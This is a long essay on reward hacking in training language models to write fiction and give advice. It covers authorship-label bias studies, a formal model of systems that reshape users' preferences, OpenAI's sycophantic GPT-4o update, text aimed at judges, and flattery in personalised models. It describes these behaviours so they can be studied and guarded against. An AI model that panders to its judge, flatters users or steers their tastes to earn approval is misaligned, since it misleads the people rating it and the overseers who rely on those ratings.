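Even if the experiment works, and people who have read fifty stories dislike a style that beginners enjoy, it isn't obvious that the beginners should defer to them. Alexander raises this doubt about the theory. Alexander's young daughter gets more joy from her favourite song, "Choo Choo Train", a relentlessly cheerful piece with train whistles, than Alexander remembers getting from anything. If artists gave up every effect that experienced people found too easy, and then every effect that was slightly less easy, only a few geniuses could make acceptable work and only a few connoisseurs could enjoy it.

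Alexander then imagines a superintelligence that finds even this work crude and admires only an object that looks to humans like a featureless sphere. Nobody would give up all human art for that reason, so why should a beginner give up "Choo Choo Train" when an expert makes the same argument? One answer is that the beginner could become the expert by reading or listening more, but no human could become the superintelligence. This is a good reason for someone who plans to keep reading, but a much weaker one for someone who wants a single story for a train journey.

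Exposure can also turn people against writing that hasn't changed. Alexander quotes a Kenyan writer whose prose now sounds to people like ChatGPT's. Kenyan schools had taught pupils to open with a proverb and use an impressive vocabulary because examiners rewarded both. A reader who has seen too much AI text may find such an essay tiresome because the style has become so common elsewhere, even though the essay is no worse than when it was first marked.

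### More information

Under this version of the test, an output hacks the reward if readers would stop approving of it once they learned a specified fact. For example, a reader may admire a line until someone points out that it doesn't mean anything, or believe a historical story until she learns that the battle in it never took place.

But new information can prejudice readers. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of the retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write a version of each. They then asked 556 people and 13 language models which of the two versions better matched the named style. Some saw the versions without authorship labels, some with correct labels, and some with the labels swapped.

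| Labels | People who chose the AI text | Language models that chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People slightly preferred GPT-4's versions when they didn't know who had written them, and this preference disappeared when they found out. Applied mechanically, the definition would count these versions as a hack, because people stopped preferring them after learning something true. But the same texts became more popular when people wrongly believed a human had written them. The labels changed people's choices without revealing anything in the text, and who wrote a passage has no bearing on whether it is in Cockney.

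Other experiments have found a similar effect. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. They told every reader who had written the story, sometimes falsely (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). Readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, and according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026), the advantage was clearest when they believed a person had written them. Across 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) found that people rated creative writing lower when they thought an AI model had written it or helped to write it. Berg told Michigan Ross, the business school where he teaches, that the team had tried humanising the AI and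 presenting the work as a collaboration, but that nothing reliably reduced the bias.

It is fair to call this a bias if the question is how well a passage is written. But Raj and colleagues found that the effect depended partly on how authentic the work seemed, and a person can reasonably care about that. Someone who reads fiction for contact with another mind has a reason to enjoy a story less when she learns that no person wrote it, and her reaction isn't a mistake about the prose. A study should therefore ask separately how good the writing is and whether people want to read it.

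A developer checking for reward hacking can avoid much of this problem, because a model wrote both the old-style story and the new one. The label may lower both ratings, but it will affect which story readers choose only if it lowers one rating more than the other.

Giving readers facts they can check in the story is also better. One group might read a note saying that the brother who drowned on page one answers the door on page three. A second group would get an equally critical note about something harmless, such as the brother's change of coat, and a third would get no note. If the first note reduces approval much more than the second, the contradiction matters to readers, but if both reduce it equally, readers may just be responding to criticism.

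It can also be useful to tell readers about a model's other outputs. If the model puts "galactic" in almost every story, telling readers this in one sentence gives them part of what they would learn from reading fifty of its stories.

Language models would make poor substitutes for informed readers in these studies. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, the difference between swapped and correct labels was 34.3 percentage points for the models and 13.7 for people. The labels shifted all 13 models' judgments in the same direction, and the models as a group still shifted that way when the label credited "an award-winning AI".

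### Without the system's influence

A system can also win approval by changing the person who gives it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a formal model of this. An ordinary reward function, R(s, a, s′), scores an action a that takes the world from state s to state s′. Carroll and colleagues write it as

R_θ(s, a, s′)

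where θ is the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same action can then earn different scores at different times, and the system's actions can change θ.

In the paper's main example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. At first Bob hates the idea and scores it at −100. Seeing one makes him a believer, and he scores each further one at 100. After three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than the system would get by leaving him alone. A system trained to maximise the total of the scores Bob gives at each step would therefore convert him, against his initial wishes.

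Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous because he now wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, but if he came to believe them, he would want it always to show them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which self's scores should count and found problems with each. The table applies six of these rules to someone who reads a model's ghost stories for a year.

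| Whose judgement counts | For the reader of ghost stories | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | What she thinks of each story as she reads it | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| Hers at the end | What she thinks after the year | Any change in her taste is allowed if it raises the final score |
| Hers at the start | What she thought before the year | It gives no weight to tastes she acquires later |
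| Hers without the system | What she would have come to think in a year without it | The system can't improve her taste beyond that |
| One chosen as correct | What she would think after expert training, say | Someone has to justify the choice |
| Every judgement she could come to hold | Whether all of them rate the system at least as highly as no system | Often only doing nothing passes |

The usual way of training language models on human choices is closest to the second rule, because raters judge a response after reading it. Training can therefore reward a response for persuading raters through flattery or by sounding authoritative, as well as for being good.

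Relying on what someone wanted at the start doesn't always prevent unwelcome influence. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that helped him become a poet would change what he wants, and he would then regret its help.

To measure influence, one needs to know what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if

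P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

which means that the likely course of her states of mind differs from what it would have been if the system had done nothing. An experiment can estimate this by randomly assigning people to use the system for a month or to do without it, and then showing both groups the same pair of stories. Recruiting people who have never used it is easier, but they may have avoided it because they already disliked its style. Even people in the second group will probably read some AI writing elsewhere, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it can be difficult to say what inaction would amount to in practice.

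Testing for influence can also conflict with testing for exposure. Carroll and colleagues discuss a recommender system that learns to show clickbait because training counts only the next click. If training covered a longer period, it would also count the user's later loss of trust, but the system would have more ways to increase its reward by changing what the user wants. Over fifty stories, a reader has time to see through a shallow effect, but the model also has time to change her taste so that she likes it.

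Immediate approval and later judgement differed over OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Results from the standard evaluations and the trial with users looked good. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users and completed the launch on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday the company could see that the behaviour was wrong, and on Monday it began to withdraw the update fully. In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

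Flattery influences the person who gives the rating, so users' approval plausibly depended on the model's influence. But OpenAI doesn't report that the people in the trial changed their minds. The company made the later judgement, drawing on wider use and more evidence. The case is good evidence that immediate approval was a poor guide, but we can't tell from it whether longer use, more information or freedom from flattery would have changed the users' ratings.

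An experiment could isolate the effect of flattery. Suppose poets show a model their poems and the model calls each one a masterpiece. Researchers could show the poems and replies to strangers, then ask both the poets and the strangers whether the assessments are fair. If the poets generally say yes and the strangers say no, the approval probably depends on being the person praised. The researchers should also try unflattering replies, since poets may think highly of their own poems whatever the model says.

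### Four answers to one question

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot's new style of ghost story is a reward hack. Four groups of 100 people choose between a story in the new style and one in the old. Three groups are regular users of the chatbot, who have seen the new style only in short answers. The fourth group has never used the chatbot.

| Group | Prefer the new style | Standard error |
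|---|---|---|
| Users, at first sight | 70% | 4.6 points |
| Users, after ten stories | 45% | 5.0 points |
| Users, after fifty stories | 30% | 4.6 points |
| People who never used the system | 40% | 4.9 points |

Suppose approval survives if most people still prefer the new style. At first sight the new style wins easily, and the training looks like a success. After fifty stories it loses just as clearly, so it counts as a hack. After ten stories approval has certainly fallen, but 45% is only one standard error below half, so the developer can't be confident that a majority has turned against the new style. If approval instead failed to survive whenever it fell by 20 points, the new style would count as a hack after ten stories. The specified change therefore has to include the threshold.

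The new style also loses among people who never used the system, by about two standard errors. Months of playful answers may have given regular users a taste for playful prose, or people who already enjoyed it may have been more likely to become regular users. Only random assignment could distinguish these explanations. Using the chatbot could make people like the style even though reading fifty stories makes them tire of it, because a voice that is charming in a short answer can become tiresome over a whole book.

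The stories and the training are the same in all four rows. The first row applies to a reader who wants one story for the train. The second applies to someone who has subscribed to a weekly story for ten weeks, and the third to the same subscriber after about a year. The goblins may be similar, so it would be useful to know what users of the Nerdy personality thought of them after a month.

### Choosing the condition

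One could say that one of the four figures shows what readers really prefer and that the others are distorted. Hume's account of true judges was an early attempt to describe the right conditions for judging. A related view in modern philosophy holds that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of her, for example one with full information, would value it. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) calls this view *idealizing subjectivism*. Carlsmith had treated it as a best guess about ethics but came to doubt that it can supply a single authoritative standard.

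One of Carlsmith's examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. You are an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. Does the ideal version of you read it? You might call it brainwashing now, but after reading it you would say that it had opened your eyes. You can't answer the question by consulting your true values, because the idealising procedure was supposed to determine what those are.

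Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the procedure. The first is to look for one that is best regardless of anyone's attitudes, and full information is the most promising candidate. But a being with full information might be as alien as Alexander's superintelligence. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light that the present Carlsmith can't understand. Someone's values might also depend on the order in which she learned things, so there could be many fully informed versions of her who want different things. And if she can't work out what to want for its own sake from the facts she has now, it is unclear why she could if she had all of them.

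If we instead use the procedure that the person herself favours, she may be as torn about procedures as she is about stories. Her present opinion about procedures could also be wrong, and this option leaves no way to correct it. The remaining option, using the procedure she would favour if she were idealised, is circular. Requiring that the person who comes out of a procedure approve of it doesn't help either because, as Carlsmith argues, such approval is too easy to obtain. Someone who could brainwash you into valuing paperclips above all else could probably also make you grateful for it.

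The same thing could happen with the ghost stories. People who have read fifty may say that nobody can judge the style after reading one, and people who have read one may reply that fifty in a row would make anyone tired of it. Each group would endorse the condition that produced its own opinion. The number of stories also has no obvious limit, since anyone who prefers fifty to ten could then ask for five hundred.

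This is a serious objection to using counterfactual preferences to judge writing quality. We started without a fact about which style is better, and now we also lack one about which condition should decide. The problem goes further than Steiner's point that several accounts of a person's wants can be equally acceptable, because even a reader whose present taste was perfectly clear would have several possible future tastes, and nothing would determine which of them she should defer to now.

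Carlsmith still sees a use for hypothetical selves where they agree. Hardly any plausible ideal version of a person would devote her life to eating bricks, so doing so would be a mistake, even if those versions disagree about much else. A developer can use agreement among conditions in the same way. If the new style had lost heavily among readers after ten stories and after fifty, among informed readers, and among people who never used the system, the case against it wouldn't depend much on which condition one favoured.

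### Tastes that people learn

Asking what readers would prefer without the system's influence has a further problem, because people normally acquire taste through influence. Parents read to them, teachers tell them what to look for, and friends lend them books. In *Taste in Art* (Böthig and Hayn-Leichsenring, 2017), a lecture on art history raised people's ratings of all the art images in the study. A lecture with microscope images of stained tissue raised ratings of some abstract art, while a lecture on the history of a town, without pictures, had no such effect. In *Cognitive and affective reflection increases appreciation for less preferred subcategories*, people who did exercises reflecting on kinds of art they liked less came to like them more and spent longer looking at them.

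Few people would call the art-history students' new appreciation a mistake just because they wouldn't have it without the lecture. Similarly, if a model teaches someone to enjoy sonnets, she wouldn't enjoy them without its influence, so the test would count successful teaching as a hack.

One possible test for separating teaching from manipulation is whether the influence would have worked whatever its content, but this test has apparent counterexamples. Carlsmith notes that if a speaker could make an audience believe anything at all, the audience has some reason to distrust its new beliefs. But people also become attached to whichever town they grew up in, and this seems innocent. The lectures are another apparent counterexample. The art-history lecture raised the ratings of every image, which looks indiscriminate, while the tissue slides had a more selective effect. Yet most people would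 regard the art-history lecture as the better education in art.

Carroll and colleagues found a similar difficulty in their formal model. Bob's case seems like manipulation because it involves conspiracy theories, but the same scores and probabilities could describe influence that seems welcome, such as when a reader dislikes difficult poetry at first and is later glad that somebody made her persist. So we can't always tell from the formal structure alone which influence is legitimate, and someone has to make that judgement. They suggest that it might help to let a reward function express a person's preferences about how her own preferences should change, which theirs can do only indirectly.

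### Fixing the condition in advance

A developer can accept all of this and still use the test, provided they fix the condition before anyone sees the results. For example, they could claim that among adults who subscribe to a weekly ghost story, at least half will prefer the new style to the old after ten weeks, when they choose between two stories they haven't read. This claim is true or false, and the developer can find out which. Its truth doesn't depend on whether the subscribers' opinion in week ten is more real than their opinion in week one.

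It should be fixed early for the same reason as the list of acceptable standards. Otherwise the developer could advertise the 70% from the example and a critic could publish the 30%, and both figures would be true. If they had agreed on ten weeks beforehand, both would have to accept the 45%.

The developer can justify the choice of condition by how people will use the system, or let the readers choose. Before starting, each reader could say whether the developer should go by their first impression, their opinion after ten stories or their opinion after fifty. Suppose 60 of the 100 readers choose ten stories, 25 choose the first impression and 15 choose fifty. The developer can then check whether each reader's approval survives under the condition that reader chose, without deciding which group is right.

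The readers should choose before the system has much chance to influence them, because otherwise self-ratification becomes a problem again. They should also be able to revise the choice in stages. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests idealising by small steps, with the person at each step approving the next, and Carlsmith thinks this is a reasonable version to defer to. A reader might agree to try ten stories, then decide whether her opinion after another ten should count for more. Each step gives the system more time to influence her next decision, so it would be sensible to have a comparison group make the same decisions while reading stories by someone else.

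Readers can also refuse to defer to their later selves. Carlsmith writes, "Your counterfactual self does not bind you." Someone may know that she would be sick of the style after fifty stories and still want to read the first three. Her later boredom doesn't make those three stories a hack if she chose her first impression as the condition for judging them, but it does if she asked for a year's worth of stories that she would still enjoy in December.

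## What each definition implies for training open-ended systems

A developer's choice among these four definitions will change how they train a model. Suppose someone trains a model to write ghost stories and saves it at the start, middle and end of training. Readers compare each saved version's stories with the original model's, without knowing which is which. The table gives the percentage of readers who prefer each saved version and the percentage that each of the two judges predicts.

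| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge | 50 | 65 | 85 |
| Held-out language model | 50 | 62 | 80 |
| Experts | 50 | 55 | 30 |
| Lay readers | 50 | 63 | 66 |
| Lay readers after fifty stories | 50 | 58 | 35 |
| Outputs with text aimed at the judge | 0% | 1% | 2% |

Suppose also that people who read fifty old-style stories turned against the new style too, so the fall to 35 isn't just people getting tired of whatever they've been reading.

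| Definition | Verdict in the middle | Verdict at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Text aimed at the judge | A hack in up to 1% of outputs | A hack in up to 2% of outputs |
| Held-out judge | No clear hack | No clear hack |
| Disagreement among readers | No clear hack | A hack |
| Preference after fifty stories | Not a hack | A hack |

The training judge's prediction rose by 35 points. Text aimed at the judge can account for at most 2 of those points, even if it turned a certain loss into a certain win wherever it appeared. The held-out judge's score rose by 30 points, so most of the gain doesn't depend on a quirk of the training judge. The gap between the two judges grew from 0 to 3 to 5 points, and a developer who counts any growing gap as a hack would object from the middle measurement onwards, although there is no evidence in these two rows that readers are unhappy.

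The readers' own choices show that the training judge's 85% was at least 19 points too high, since only between 30% and 66% of readers preferred the final version, depending on the mix of experts and lay readers. Midway through training, the judge's error was between 2 and 10 points. The last stretch of training also gained 3 points among lay readers and lost 25 among experts, which is a group loss. After reading fifty stories, lay readers liked the final version almost as little as the experts did at first sight. Perhaps the experts had already read a lot of similar prose, but the two groups might object to different things, and the developer would have to ask them to find out.

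| Definition | What the developer changes | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text aimed at the judge | Strips it before scoring | A check on every output | The story itself panders to the judge |
| Held-out judge | Rotates judges and stops early | Finding judges that really differ | The judges share a taste |
| Disagreement among readers | Trains on the spread of judgments, or on each user's taste | Many more judgments, with a record of who made them | The model flatters each user |
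| Preference under other conditions | Collects delayed feedback and limits influence | Months of waiting | The model can't help anyone's taste develop |

### Stripping text and rotating judges

The developer has to strip the boast before the judge sees the output. If the developer only cleans up the finished product, training will already have rewarded the boast, and the model will keep writing it. A simple method is to have the model put the story in a separate field and send the judge only that field, but the model can still move the boast into the story. A narrator might begin by saying that nobody who heard this tale ever slept soundly again. Many good ghost stories begin that way, so a filter strict enough to remove the line would damage them too.

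Rotating judges reduces the gain from exploiting any one judge's mistakes, much as rubric dropout does with criteria, as long as the judges make different mistakes. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked language models whether summaries were supported by the articles they summarised. Two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. The language models tested matched the human labels in only 70% to 74% of cases, so the two reasoning models must have both disagreed with the human label on at least a fifth of the summaries. Some of those labels were probably wrong, but switching from one model to the other would change the judgments less than a developer might expect.

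Stopping early requires a decision about whose scores count. A developer who stops when the held-out model's score falls would never have stopped in the ghost-story run. One who stops as soon as the score on any acceptable standard falls, and who counts the experts' taste as one of those standards, would stop near the middle. Lay readers' scores on first reading would then be 3 points lower, and some of those readers might reasonably object that the experts' taste had denied them stories they would have enjoyed more.

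### Aligning the judge with experts

The developer can also try to repair the judge. Meta's researchers announced one such attempt, called "unslop", in September 2026, and Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave the details a month later in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They took published computer-science papers, removed one section from each, such as the abstract or the conclusion, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 then judged which version was better, seeing each pair in both orders. The judges chose the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judging used rubrics produced by a standard method, the AI version scored higher every time.

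The standard rubrics listed the claims and results in each paper, so they rewarded a section for including as many of them as possible. The human authors lost points because they had deliberately left most of that material for other sections. Training on these rubrics would teach a model to turn every introduction into a summary of the whole paper.

To repair the rubrics, Li and colleagues assumed that the expert's version was better. A language model repeatedly revised the instructions for writing rubrics, and the researchers kept the revision that put the human sections furthest ahead. On five papers held back from this process, the human sections went from 4.2 points behind to 2.76 ahead. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model, on the new rubrics. They produced a second set of rubrics to catch the remaining faults, trained on both sets, and used a third set only for checking.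 The human original scores 10 in the table.

| Qwen3.5-27B | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Trained on the first set | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Trained on both sets | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

Training on the first set alone made the model much worse by the standard of the second. Training on both reversed this decline and raised the score on the third set, which the model had never trained on. This is good evidence for changing the standard during training, although all three sets came from the same procedure and may share its faults.

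The evidence from human judges is much thinner. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reported that Jason Weston, one of the researchers, had announced that "we've solved the AI slop problem". In blind comparisons, people preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2 for paper sections and by 19 to 1 for continuations of novels. The researchers made all 38 judgments themselves, 18 of them on sections of their own papers. The comparisons didn't include the experts' originals, so they show that the model improved on a fairly weak starting point, not that it writes as well as an expert. On Wikipedia articles, the same method raised the model's rubric score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 without it. Li and colleagues think the judge used in training may have been too weak for that task.

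The repaired judge also missed a large change in style. The average sentence in the stories grew from 13.4 to 27.1 words, while the human originals averaged 17.1. The researchers then added a reward for resembling the originals in twelve features that a program can count, which brought the average down to 19.7 words. The rubric score was 8.2 with or without this reward. The change in sentence length is certainly drift, but whether it is a decline in quality is arguable, since long sentences aren't a fault in themselves.

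Someone also has to choose the experts. Li and colleagues based their rubrics for stories on old novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners. For the papers, one of Meta's language models rated the writing in 400 papers and the researchers took the 13 it rated highest, so a language model helped choose the experts whose writing was meant to correct language models. In the ghost-story run, a judge aligned with experts would presumably have marked down the final version. That would fix the problem if the stories were for readers like the experts, but if they were for lay readers choosing on first impression, the developer would have replaced one taste with another.

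Another repair from Meta makes a different assumption, that a stronger model's answers are better than a weaker model's. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, found that simple machine-written rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy at picking the better of two answers from 55.6% to 42.9%. Their method raised it to 73.3%. It splits broad criteria into narrower ones and discards any criterion that favours the weaker model's answers. This shortcut is sensible for their test, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, but in fiction it could discard the only criterion that penalises the stronger model's mannerisms.

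### Learning from edits

An expert's text differs from a model's in hundreds of ways, and a reward model trained to compare them can learn irrelevant ones. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) instead used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had revised and scored before and after editing. The two versions of each paragraph differ only where the writer thought a change was needed, so a reward model trained on them has fewer irrelevant differences to learn from.

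Their best reward model picked the preferred text in 74% of the comparisons in a benchmark of writing quality, compared with 41% for GPT-4o. They then used it to choose the best of 20 edited versions of a draft, and had nine experienced writers rank the results without using the scores. The chosen edit had an average rank of 1.58 out of 3, ahead of a randomly selected edit (2.09) and the first draft (2.26). Larger differences in score also predicted preferences better. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point of each other, and 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart.

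A developer could use this calibration by ignoring small differences in score during training. But the reward model agreed with ordinary users' votes only 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. It learned the taste of one group of trained writers, so it would be a poor judge for a product aimed at everyone. Picking the best of 20 edits also puts much less optimization pressure on the reward model than reinforcement learning does, so the experiment can't show whether the scores would remain reliable if a policy trained on them for hundreds of steps.

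### Reading what the judge rewards

It helps to know what a judge is rewarding before repairing it. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from OpenAI that translates a reward model into a readable rubric. One language model writes candidate rubrics, and another uses each rubric to judge pairs of responses. A rubric scores higher the more closely these judgments match the reward model's, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to write higher-scoring rubrics.

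They applied the method to two reward models, one trained on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on the choices of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for ordinary users favoured responses that sounded confident and accepted the user's premise, and it described concrete results as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". The experts' rubric penalised invented details and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email. The two groups saw different prompts and responses, so not all of the contrast comes from their preferences. A third reward model, trained on people's judgments of how web pages look, gave a higher score to a page with a better layout even though some of its buttons were broken.

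A developer can sort the criteria in such a rubric into questions of fact, such as whether a button works, and questions of taste, such as whether a layout is attractive. If the page is meant to be used, a judge that overlooks broken buttons needs to be fixed.

However, the translated rubrics matched only about 76% of the reward model's choices for ordinary users. They could easily miss a preference for goblins, or describe it with an innocent phrase such as "playful tone". Sodhi and colleagues also say it is unclear whether training on a rubric with one criterion deleted would reliably remove the corresponding behaviour. In the goblin case, OpenAI removed the whole score.

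### Training on the spread, or on each user

A judge that recorded who made each choice could have predicted 66% for lay readers and 30% for experts at the end of the ghost-story run. Distributional preference learning could have predicted a split even without that record. But predicting how readers will divide doesn't determine which story the model should write. If the developer takes a weighted average of the two groups, the middle version wins when the experts' weight is above about 11%, and the final version wins when it is below that, but it is hard to see what could justify giving experts a weight of 12% rather than 10%.

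*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that developers should stop averaging preferences, because someone in the minority on several questions of style gets a model that suits her badly on each of them. A personalised model could give each reader what she wants. This is attractive for fiction because no one has to decide which reader is right.

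It also takes effort from each user, who has to supply evidence of her taste. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) presents a method for building personal reward models that typically works with fewer than 25 comparisons per user. If a reader picks the whimsical story in 15 of 25 pairs, her rate is 60% with a standard error of about 10 points, so she may have no preference. Faults also become harder to find. OpenAI noticed the goblins partly because many users were complaining about the same model. If each user's model had a different verbal tic, no complaint would look like part of a pattern.

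The characteristic failure is flattery. *SynthesizeMe!* warns that personalised models will learn to say what the user most wants to hear. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured part of this problem by writing 3,298 messages in which a user makes a doubtful claim and counting how often a model agreed when it should have corrected or qualified the claim. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different user also raised it, so the models weren't only responding to this user's opinions. A long, impersonal analytical text lowered inappropriate agreement slightly.

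The effect doesn't seem inevitable. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also linked user profiles to more agreement, but information about the user did not make GPT 5.1 more sycophantic. A rubric's wording can also contribute to sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on rubrics that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than a model trained on rubrics that played those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

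### Delayed feedback and limited influence

If a developer cares what readers think after ten weeks, and each round of training waits for new ratings, there would be about five rounds a year. The ratings would also be for a version of the model that had since changed, and a reader who is tired of the style after fifty stories may not know which stories made her tired of it.

The developer would probably train a second model to predict the delayed ratings from the story alone, and use its predictions as the reward. This is much faster than waiting for readers, but the predictions are another proxy, so the developer would need to keep collecting delayed ratings from a sample of readers. A reader's thumbs-up after a single story shouldn't count for much, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

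Limiting influence conflicts with personalisation. Suppose a reader initially chooses whimsical stories 55% of the time. The system responds to this slight preference by showing her more of them, and after three months she chooses them 75% of the time. Similar readers who didn't use the system still choose them 55% of the time, so the system probably caused the 20-point increase. A personalised system should now use 75%, since that is her current taste. A system that limits its influence should use 55%, and will then keep giving her stories she no longer enjoys as much. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) notes the same tension in conversation, where personalisation can make users both more satisfied and easier to manipulate.

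As a partial compromise, the system could include some random stories, so that the reader keeps seeing what else she might like. It could also show her the profile it has built and ask whether she wants it to follow her new taste. However, random stories will please her less on average, and few people enjoy reviewing settings. Whatever the developer chooses, they should report the benefits and side effects of personalisation together, as *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes.

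In fiction, a mistake in either direction is usually mild, since someone who has drifted towards whimsical ghost stories has lost very little. It is more worrying if she has drifted towards a political opinion or a medical belief because a system got higher ratings by agreeing with her.

### Advice, argument and research

When a model produces advice, arguments or research, part of the quality of its output is a matter of fact. Advice to leave a job can turn out badly, an argument can depend on a false premise, and a proposed experiment can fail. But finding out may take months or a lot of money, while a judge can respond to confident prose in seconds. If training rewards that quick response, the model can earn reward by being persuasive even when it is wrong.

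*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) shows how far reviewers' scores for a research idea can diverge from their scores for the finished project. In the study, 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average effectiveness scores.

| | Before the work | After the work |
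|---|---|---|
| Language model's ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Experts' ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |

The experts' small lead at the end isn't statistically significant, but the scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than the scores for the experts' ideas. Nobody had trained the model on the reviewers' scores, so this isn't reward hacking. But training on the scores given before the experiments would have rewarded the ideas that held up less well. A developer who did this could discover a hack in the ordinary sense, but only by paying dozens of researchers to do the experiments.

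Automated checks can catch some of the problems that expert reviewers find. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists wrote rubrics for open research problems before seeing any AI-written papers. An automated grader using these rubrics agreed with the experts in all 41 judgments of whether a paper had followed the direction it was given. The rubrics also covered about 97% of the major weaknesses that experts later found, and the grader agreed with the experts about roughly 80% of those. One expert complained that the paper didn't tell a story, which the rubrics weren't meant to detect. In the study, the rubrics check necessary conditions, and expert reviewers judge scientific merit.

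How a developer combines the scores also matters. Suppose a judge scores advice out of 10 for accuracy and out of 10 for style, then adds the two scores. A charming answer with 5 for accuracy and 9 for style beats a plain one with 8 and 5, by 14 to 13. If an answer needs at least 7 for accuracy before style counts, the plain one wins. The threshold only helps if style has little effect on the accuracy score. To test this, the developer can rewrite an answer in flat prose without changing its claims, and separately replace a true claim with a false one without changing the style. If the accuracy score falls for the flat version but not for the false one, the judge is scoring style instead of accuracy.

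The choice of people also matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how often people preferred more and less agreeable responses to users who had made unjustified moral or interpersonal claims. In votes from an open website, the more agreeable response led by 23.4 points. In a dataset that sampled people across five countries to study their values, it trailed by 2.3 points. The responses also differed between the two datasets, so the choice of people may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer who trained only on the website's votes could easily teach a model to side with the user in every dispute.

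Personalisation can still be useful for advice if it changes how the advice is given but not its substance. For example, someone who asks whether she can leave her job without notice may want a blunt answer or a gentle one, but the terms of her contract are the same in either case.
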